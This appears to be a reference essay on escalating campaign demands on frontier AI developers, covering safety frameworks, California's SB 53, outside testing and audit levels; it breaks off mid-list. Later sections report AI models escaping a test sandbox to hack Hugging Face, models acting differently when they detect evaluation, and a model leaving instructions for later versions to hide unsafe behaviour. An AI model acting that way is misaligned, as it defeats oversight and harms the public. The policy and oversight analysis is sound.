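# Escalation ladders for demands on frontier AI developers

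## What an escalation ladder is and how to judge one

An escalation ladder is a planned sequence of demands in which each demand requires more of its target than the one before. Environmental and animal-welfare groups have used escalation ladders against banks, timber companies and restaurant chains. Campaigners now use them against frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some campaigners ultimately want a published account of how a company tests for severe risks, while others want outside inspectors, slower development or an outright ban. All of them have to decide what to ask for first, because the first concession changes what a company will concede next.

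A demand here means a specific action that people outside a developer's management ask it to take or accept, and a rung is one demand in a ladder. For example, when The Midas Project, a nonprofit that runs public campaigns on AI safety, called on the startup Cognition to release a safety policy covering its autonomous coding agent, that request was a rung. A hook is a feature of a granted demand that makes the next one easier to win. Published safety policies have a hook because they put companies' promises in writing. This allowed Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, to grade them in a public report card, and he judged both the policies and the companies' compliance much worse than he had hoped. Relabeling means meeting a demand in name only, by renaming existing practice or supplying a weaker substitute. For example, if campaigners asked for outside testing, a developer might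 have a second in-house team repeat the first team's tests and publish the result as an "independent review".

### Where the pressure comes from

A ladder only works if someone can impose consequences on a developer that refuses. For AI developers, employees are probably best placed to do this. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would hurt hiring and retention. Someone replying to The Midas Project's announcement similarly guessed that AI companies likely worry more than food companies do about losing people to competitors, and much less about public image. Employees have already used this leverage. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) covered a July letter from employees of some of the largest AI companies, whose supporters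 included vice presidents at Meta and Google. At OpenAI alone, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Those three worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them in autumn 2026. They say it punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Huo (2026) reports both accounts in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak and colleagues say former coworkers are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta sees a similar trend across the technology industry over the past decade. Workers have won some disputes, such as getting Google to cancel Project Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China. These wins have become rarer, in part because companies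 retaliate more and sign contracts that rule out cancellation under worker pressure. Staff pressure will probably become less effective the more a campaign uses it.

Customers can leave, though it is hard to tell how many do. In March 2026 a group called QuitGPT urged people to drop ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), the group claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but its count included people who had only pledged to stop or shared the news. Even if all of them had cancelled, they would have been under 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. Anthropic, meanwhile, gained enough new users to top Apple's App Store. Customers who move to a rival can punish one company for lagging behind the others, but they have much less influence over practices the whole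 industry shares.

Journalists put pressure on executives and politicians by reporting what employees know. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* collected the reactions. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Bad publicity may also hurt shareholders. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied campaigns that accused companies of misleading environmental and social claims, and found that share prices fell when the accusations came out. Most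 of the targets were large, visible firms in consumer-facing industries or oil and gas, so the result applies better to the maker of ChatGPT than to a startup that sells to other software companies.

Courts offer a more direct route. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that in the same month four nonprofits, including the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to block further development of their models. Legislators are slower still, but a law can bind every developer at once, so no company has to fear that its rivals will gain if it holds back. Campaigners differ over how long to wait for a law. The founder of The Midas Project considers regulation the most promising answer, but turned to companies because regulation was not coming quickly enough.

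### When a company gives in

Campaigners work with a rule of thumb: a company yields when resisting costs it at least as much as giving in. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, give the formal version. They treat a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The activist names a demand, promises a reward if the company meets it and threatens harm if it refuses. Let C be the profit the company loses by conceding, H the harm it suffers by refusing and B the value of the reward. The company concedes if and only if

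C ≤ H + B.

Rewards tend to be small because a seal of approval needs continual monitoring and customers may not respond to an activist's praise. Campaigns therefore rely mostly on the threatened harm, H. Whether the company complies or refuses, it ends up worse off than if nobody had targeted it, which the two economists say makes a campaign similar to extortion. They also allow for companies that refuse on principle however great the harm or reward, and no ladder works on those companies unless it leads to a law.

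An online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a study from Stanford's business school, gives the rule some support. In the experiment, a confrontational activist threatened to harm a company while a cooperative one offered to work with it. Participants offered the cooperative activist more when the confrontational one threatened greater harm. Because people in an online game may behave differently from an AI company's board, the result supports the direction of the effect but is little evidence of its size.

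Suppose three rungs would cost a developer 2, 5 and 10 units, and a campaign can inflict 6 units of harm for each refusal. Under this rule, a company that considers each demand separately accepts the first two and refuses the third. The campaign can reuse its threat after each win, so if every rung cost 2 units, it could win them all in turn. It fails at the third rung because the steps get more expensive. Baron and Diermeier treat this as the normal case, and in their model each further unit of concession cuts profit by more than the last. To win the third rung, the campaign must be able to inflict 4 more units of harm, or something must reduce the cost by 4 units.

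Winning can give a group the means to do extra harm to a target, because a win brings donations and a reputation for following through. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group whose campaigns the paper discusses throughout, asked each company in an industry to do more than the previous one. The Midas Project chose Cognition for similar reasons. It expected larger targets to take more resources to beat, so it wanted supporters and a reputation before it took on the biggest developers. Its founder had seen animal-welfare groups start by campaigning against foie gras in local restaurants and eventually take on McDonald's over eggs from caged hens.

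Some hooks reduce what a company loses by accepting a limit. Part of that loss is ground to competitors that have not accepted the limit, so a company that has conceded has a reason to want its competitors to concede too. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network on lending, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call the next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same, and the group accepted. Frontier developers watch one another closely, so a first concession with this effect would be a great help to whoever makes the second demand. Other hooks increase the harm an activist can do. Once a promise is public and specific, a journalist or an employee can easily show that the company broke it, and in the model, an activist who can do harm more easily can ask for more.

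A company can also anticipate later demands. In the example above, a developer that expects the 5-unit demand to follow once it grants the 2-unit one will put the total cost of conceding at 7. If a single refusal would end the matter at a cost of 6, it will refuse the first demand, even though that demand alone would cost it only 2. Baron and Diermeier analyse a closely related hold-up problem, in which a company will not improve its practices voluntarily if activists cannot credibly promise to leave it alone afterwards. If they can, they may accept a voluntary change less than half as large as the one a campaign would have demanded, because they avoid the expense of campaigning. A group can earn that credibility by keeping its word with earlier targets, but it cannot bind other groups. A ladder for AI developers therefore needs stated conditions for moving up, such as a new incident or a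 missed deadline. Otherwise, the company will see every concession as inviting further demands.

### Looking better and being better

In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tyler Johnston also warns that campaigns meant to improve companies' behaviour can easily reward them for appearances instead. His example was a campaign against responsible scaling policies, early safety frameworks that set out what developers would do as their models became more capable. The campaign ran advertisements quoting AI leaders who had admitted that things could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston thought it was good that leaders made such admissions and that companies published policies, even inadequate ones. If campaigners use both against companies, he argued, executives learn to say less and companies learn that having no policy attracts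 less trouble than having a weak one. He contrasted this with Mercy for Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a single commitment on the treatment of chickens, showing Popeyes and its competitors that they would face less pressure if they led the field.

One critic defended the advertisements as fair because the public ought to know that people are building the technology despite seeing a real chance of catastrophe. Another thought there was almost no risk that AI executives would go quiet, and recommended that some groups apply more pressure while others gave more praise. Johnston agreed that groups could divide these roles but argued that none should attack the incremental step itself. In his experience of campaigning for cage-free eggs, activists who called the reform a scam only spread the belief that it was meaningless. The second critic accepted that narrower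 point and retracted the comment.

Research on greenwashing, the environmental counterpart, gives Johnston about half of what he needs. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled a company that decides what to disclose when an activist may audit it and punish it for disclosing only good news. In the model, more activist pressure reduces greenwashing, but it also leads some companies to disclose less, and these are the ones with good records. *Scrutinizing Corporate Sustainability Claims*, a study from the business school INSEAD, found that companies did publish less environmental information after campaigners accused them of environmental greenwashing. However, those accused over climate claims also cut their greenhouse gas emissions.

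Johnston's fear about executives has not come true so far. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco suit use past warnings by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic against their companies, which is the use Johnston had in mind. But according to CBS News, both men were still publicly supporting an industry-wide slowdown in October 2026, a month before the suit. Johnston's point about written policies is harder to dismiss, because a company can make a policy vaguer without outsiders noticing for a while.

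### When a look-alike pays

Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as selective disclosure of good news that leaves an overly positive image. Their best example involves no false statements. A voluntary US programme let electric utilities choose whether to report greenhouse gas emissions for single projects or for the whole company. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions although their actual emissions rose, while utilities outside the programme cut theirs.

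The choice facing such a company fits in one line. The rule below is this reference's own illustration and comes from no study. Take a company that has already decided not to refuse a demand, and let C again be the cost of real compliance. Let r be the cost of a look-alike, d the chance that outsiders detect it and F the penalty if they do. The company will substitute the look-alike when

r + d × F < C.

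Suppose honest compliance costs a developer C = 10, a look-alike costs r = 2, and getting caught adds a penalty of F = 12. If the chance of detection is d, the look-alike's expected cost is 2 + 12d, which is less than 10 whenever d is below two thirds. The expected cost is 8 at a 50% chance of detection and 12.8 at a 90% chance.

H, the harm from refusing, does not appear in the formula. A campaign that doubles its threat against refusal will get more companies to agree, but it won't affect whether they comply or fake it. The penalty must also be large enough. With these costs, if F is 8 or less, the look-alike costs no more than compliance even when detection is certain. Relabeling also becomes more attractive as a ladder rises. If the next rung costs 20 while the look-alike still costs 2 and the penalty is still 12, the company will fake compliance at any rate of detection. One remedy is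 to make the company carry out the real demand if it is caught. That adds C to the penalty, which in the first example lowers the break-even chance of detection from two thirds to a little over one third.

Detection is often the weakest term. Before OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract, Anthropic sought legal guarantees that the military would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government declined. OpenAI then announced a deal with what its chief executive called "technical safeguards", which KTVU reported were met with widespread skepticism. The safeguards may have been as good as the guarantees Anthropic sought, but a customer deciding whether to cancel had little way to find out.

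### Five tests for a first demand

These arguments lead to five questions to ask of any demand that might open a ladder.

1. Can outsiders check it? "Publish the results of this test before release" passes and "take safety seriously" does not. Access counts here as well as wording: an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records, can see things that no reader of a published report can.

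2. What hook does it leave? It might be a dated promise, a person with access, or a competitor that now has a reason to match the concession. A demand that a company can grant and forget leaves the campaign where it started, with a more expensive rung ahead.

3. How easily can the company relabel it? The wording should settle who does the work, on which models and by what date, since every gap lowers the cost of a look-alike.

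4. Can the company withdraw it? The people who write a voluntary promise to pause training can also delete it. A contract gives someone else a say, and a statute takes the decision out of the company's hands.

5. What has the campaign gained if it stops there? Many do stop. The Rainforest Action Network planned on three to five years and a million dollars a year for each campaign, and once spent eight years on two Mitsubishi companies although it was clear early on that they would change little. AI campaigners expect to have less time than that. In the cage-free case Johnston could point to evidence that the reform nearly halved the hours hens spent suffering, so the hens were better off even if the campaigners never won anything further. A first demand whose whole value lies in the second is a bet that the second will come.

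## From published safety frameworks to legal enforcement

Many campaigners and governments begin by asking a developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. They then ask the company to follow the framework and report on how it is doing so, and finally seek a law that penalises the company for breaking the framework. California has had such a law in force since January 2026.

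### Getting companies to publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Governments turned the idea into a demand at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, agreeing to publish their own frameworks, and four more signed later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

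METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight signatories. Six had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without saying how it would manage severe risks, which is the simplest form of relabeling. The only consequence any of the eight faced for signing and not delivering was a line on METR's website.

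Some published frameworks commit developers to more than others. METR compared the twelve on nine features and found that all describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a process for updating the document. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Eight say when the company would halt development. Only seven say the company intends to test its models hard enough to avoid underestimating what they can do. A threshold is of little use without such testing, because weak tests can make a model appear to be below it.

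Even a framework that covers every topic may be hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the documents of twelve developers, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to check later whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Campaigners can therefore make an easy follow-up demand by asking each company to adopt clauses that a competitor has already accepted, which the company will struggle to call impractical.

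### Checking whether companies keep their promises

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House show how hard it is to move from publication to compliance. Fifteen companies made eight commitments in 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on each. The indicators included whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reported the results of its safety evaluations. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, released by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

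Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run it. The average on that commitment was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

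These scores measure what companies disclose more directly than what they do. A company could score zero because it broke its promise, or because it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their weights, and that some signatories barely develop models at all. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies leave their weights unprotected, but much better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they did, more than a year after all but one of the companies had signed. By then, the White House had set up no mechanism to find out.

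The wording of the commitments caused some of the trouble. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that lagged behind its rivals could keep releasing models without the commitments ever applying. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state their goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also suggest that each signatory publish a report after six months on what it did for each commitment, especially what it changed. Campaigners could add such a deadline to a request for a framework with almost no extra work for the company, and they would then have a date to follow up.

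When no one enforces a commitment, campaigners can only complain if a developer breaks it. In 2025, the campaign group PauseAI and a group of UK parliamentarians accused Google of failing to honour its Seoul commitments when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. These critics could cite the commitments, but because the commitments were voluntary, no regulator or court was responsible for deciding whether Google had met them.

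### How California made the promises binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made published safety frameworks legally enforceable. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, the legislature passed it in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its central clause, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

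Each company, rather than legislators, sets the thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one. The law then requires the company to do what it wrote. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will test every new model for hacking ability before release, and it releases one without the test. Before 2026, campaigners could embarrass the company over this, but now the state can also sue.

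Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a developer liable for a penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, so a campaign group that spots a breach can publicise it and ask the Attorney General to act, but cannot sue under this law.

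This design made the law easier to pass because it builds on frameworks that companies had already published. A legislature that sets its own safety standard has to decide what good testing looks like, and companies can object that the standard is unworkable. They can hardly say that about a standard they wrote themselves and have told the public they follow. In the previous section's bargaining rule, voluntary publication had lowered C, the cost of conceding, before the bill was introduced. Anthropic, whose framework had been public for two years, supported the bill.

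SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Employers may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and they must maintain an anonymous reporting channel. That protection matters for enforcement because employees are often the only people who could notice that a company had skipped a step in its framework.

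Most of this reporting goes only to the government. The California Legislature's bill requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, meaning the use of their own models inside the company. The bill also exempts those assessments and reports of critical incidents from the state's public records law. A journalist who wants to compare a company's framework with its conduct still has to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

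Legislators accepted some of these limits to get the bill passed. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the amendments they made. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and moved the internal-use assessments out of public view. They also narrowed some categories of critical incident to those that actually cause harm, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The changes to public disclosure and whistleblower protections make it less likely that anyone will detect a breach, and the lower cap reduces what a company loses if someone does.

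The cap is low enough that the fine alone will rarely deter a large developer. Suppose that adding a promised safeguard would delay a release and cost a company $50 million in sales. With fines capped at $1 million per violation, a court would have to find more than 50 violations before the fines exceeded the sales the company saved by skipping the safeguard, even if it was certain to be caught. Under the original $10 million cap, the court would have to find more than five. A company that breaks its framework also risks losing staff, customers and political goodwill once a court says so publicly. These losses probably matter more than the fine, but they depend on someone bringing a case.

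### The first complaint under the law

The Midas Project tried to start one within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, intended to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

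OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nolan reports that the company argued a high cyber rating triggers the safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work unaided for long stretches. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, answered that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

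Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence depends on assessing long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no definitive way to measure. It says it relies instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If a safeguard depends on a condition that nobody can measure well, the company that wrote the condition also decides whether it applies. Campaigners reading a new framework should look for such conditions before any model triggers them, while the company has less at stake in whether they apply.

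In response to the complaint, OpenAI had to defend its reading of one sentence and admit that the sentence was unclear, which it had little reason to do while the framework was voluntary. However, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the complaint has become public. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

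The same safeguards came up again in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines, and mentioned the February dispute over the same safeguards. But according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Wiener called that a mistake. Part of the reason may be the amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm. Governor Gavin Newsom had also vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

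California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older, more general law. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither that article nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards.

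Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. A company that misleads the public about its safety practices can be sued under ordinary consumer law, even if it made the statement outside a safety framework. The consumer-law claim may be the more useful precedent for campaigners in places without an equivalent of SB 53, although the court has yet to rule.

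The attack also changed what OpenAI was willing to accept. In August the company said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company under scrutiny has good reason to sound cooperative, so the statement is only modest evidence that OpenAI's views have changed. It is still useful to whoever drafts the amendment, because OpenAI will find it awkward to argue that the existing law goes far enough.

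### Promising less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Johnston worried about this effect when he warned against campaigns that attack companies for having weak policies. Under SB 53, companies risk a financial penalty as well as embarrassment. The law requires them to publish a framework, but they can choose softer wording for it.

In frameworks written before the law took effect, the wording affects how easily an outsider could show that a developer had broken a commitment. In the passages that METR reproduces, Meta writes that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. An outsider could show that Meta had broken this commitment, at least if Meta admitted that the model had crossed the threshold. Amazon says its developers will apply "appropriate safeguards" to a model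 that crosses a threshold, which leaves Amazon to decide what is appropriate. xAI uses numerical benchmarks more than most developers do, but its framework introduces them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so xAI would keep its word even if it never used them.

Companies can also revise a framework after publishing it. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025, followed by version 3.0 in February 2026 and four further revisions by November. Frequent updates can be reasonable, because models change quickly and tests that are never revised soon become useless. But a developer can also use a revision to drop a promise shortly before it becomes hard to keep, and outsiders will notice only if somebody compares the versions, which METR's archive allows anyone to do.

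Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. In a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the widely read AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says this proves that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He expects that other developers could do the same with any risk report that a law requires.

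A company could have a respectable reason for keeping two documents, and having both does not prove that the legal one is weaker. Its lawyers will want the legal document to contain only promises it is certain to keep, while its safety staff may want a more ambitious policy that they can revise as they learn. If a single document had to serve both purposes, the lawyers would probably win. But SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to comply with its own "frontier AI framework", so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may fall outside that clause. The company would then get public credit for the more ambitious document while being legally bound by the other. The prohibition on misleading statements could cover some of these promises, but proving that a statement was misleading is harder than showing that the company skipped a step.

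Campaigners can guard against this by asking that the legal framework include every safety commitment the company advertises elsewhere, or that the company publish a list of the commitments left out. The list would take little work to produce and would show how much of the company's policy the state can enforce.

### Whether disclosure had to come first

Amodei defends this order of demands in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own, but not what form these risks would take, how to test for them or which safeguards would work. Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, and a law drafted in advance could easily have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real danger. Waiting also carried a risk, which he describes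 using the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

Amodei first favoured requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, so that legislators could use that evidence to write narrow rules once the risks were clearer. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Amodei now says that stage is over because "the risks are clearly here". His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed that frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He wants binding rules modelled on aviation regulation, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models. He thinks AI may later become dangerous enough to need much tougher controls, but that legislators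 should wait for evidence of this before imposing them. This is an escalation ladder in which demands become stricter as evidence of danger grows, rather than as a campaign gains strength.

Amodei combines two arguments that have different implications. One is that nobody knew enough to write good rules, and the other is that most policymakers could not be persuaded to go further than disclosure, which he admits felt like "all that was possible". If ignorance was the obstacle, stronger laws in 2024 might have done harm, and advocates were right to ask for less. But advocates could have asked for more and settled for disclosure when they lost if the obstacle was political. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 suggests that politics was a good part of the obstacle. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour a law that required what it was already doing.

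In *Against AI Half Measures*, four legal scholars and policy researchers, including Hartzog and Richards, reject the idea that disclosure is a safe place to start. They argue that transparency alone does not produce accountability, because correcting a problem also requires a legal standard and someone with the power to apply it. They draw on decades of privacy law, in which companies turned audits and assessments into box-ticking exercises while continuing the practices the rules were meant to restrain. Their greater worry is that half measures give the impression that lawmakers have done enough. They would go directly to duties of care, bans on the most dangerous uses and a right for individuals to sue.

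SB 53 partly addresses this objection because it makes a company's disclosures enforceable by penalty. It does not set a minimum standard for what the company must promise, so a developer that faithfully follows a poor framework complies fully. It also gives individuals no right to sue for a breach.

The worry that a transparency law would satisfy legislators has not come true so far. New York's RAISE Act built on SB 53, and Illinois then became the first state to require outside safety auditors, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes. Illinois acted before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain its decision. However, legislators in these states already wanted to regulate AI, and they might have passed stronger laws sooner if disclosure had not been available as a compromise.

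It is harder to say whether disclosure taught regulators what Amodei hoped. Mowshowitz doubts that the law can force a reluctant company to be candid, but he says the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal things that embarrass the companies or are very alarming. This is a real benefit, but it came mostly from companies that cooperated. The Hugging Face attack is less encouraging. The public learned of it because Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion, and OpenAI then disclosed its role. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued two months later, saying it still did not know the full scope of the problem because the company had not answered its detailed questions.

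## From outside testing to embedded evaluators to mandatory audits

Outsiders still have to trust a company's own account of whether it followed its published safety framework. In another escalation ladder, campaigners seek outside checks. They first ask a developer to let an outside group test its models, then to accept embedded evaluators, and finally ask legislators to require audits. By the end of 2026, leading developers had allowed outside testing, Anthropic and OpenAI had each accepted some form of embedded evaluation, and Illinois had passed a law requiring audits from 2028.

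### What an outsider can establish

Outside testing is already routine at the leading companies. METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it uses such tests to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards.

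Testers usually work on the company's terms. Some get no access before a release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 business days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A reader who learns that a model "passed external testing" therefore knows very little. To fix this, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

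AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The auditor examines a particular system and can establish how it behaved under the auditor's tests, but has to take the company's word on much else, such as how the system was trained. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for every frontier system, by which they mean any within a year of the state of the art.

At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. The work could include reading governance records, checking how the company allocates its computing power and interviewing staff. An AAL-2 audit could provide some evidence of whether the company's safety process works as described, as well as whether one model behaves well. The paper sets this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

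At AAL-3, the auditor relies on still fewer assumptions and covers the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important, for which they would have to know that no significant record was missing or altered. Neither level is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to run early pilots.

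How long an audit's findings stay valid matters at every level, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper recommends periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when those assumptions stop holding.

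Several of the paper's 40-odd authors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for them. The levels are still useful to campaigners. A company can easily describe what it already does as "independent review", but if campaigners ask for AAL-2 and it offers a few weeks of tests on one model, they can show that it hasn't met the request.

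### Why testing the finished model misses things

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them, argues that tests on a finished model are becoming less informative because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) says the worst case is a model that can both deceive and recognise tests, because it could behave well during an evaluation and differently after release. More tests of the same kind will not help much in that case. Evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

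Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. It also cites OpenAI's own finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Evaluators could look for this in the training records, but could easily miss it if they saw only the finished model.

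Developers object that training records contain their most valuable secrets. Apollo Research answers that an outside assessor can review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. It accepts that developers understand their own training runs far better than an outsider could. But it argues that detecting a model that covertly pursues its own aims takes different skills from building models and gives a company little commercial advantage, so one outside team could develop the skill and serve several developers. Apollo says this works only if outside assessment of training becomes normal across the industry. Apollo has a financial interest because it would sell the service, but its point about models that recognise tests holds no matter who does the assessing.

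Companies also use models internally long before releasing them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover this internal deployment because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, so an audit that started when the company prepared a release would have come too late.

### The September pledges

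On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan for slowing AI development. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control the oversight.

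Neither pledge came with terms, and evaluators moved quickly to supply some. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out five conditions:

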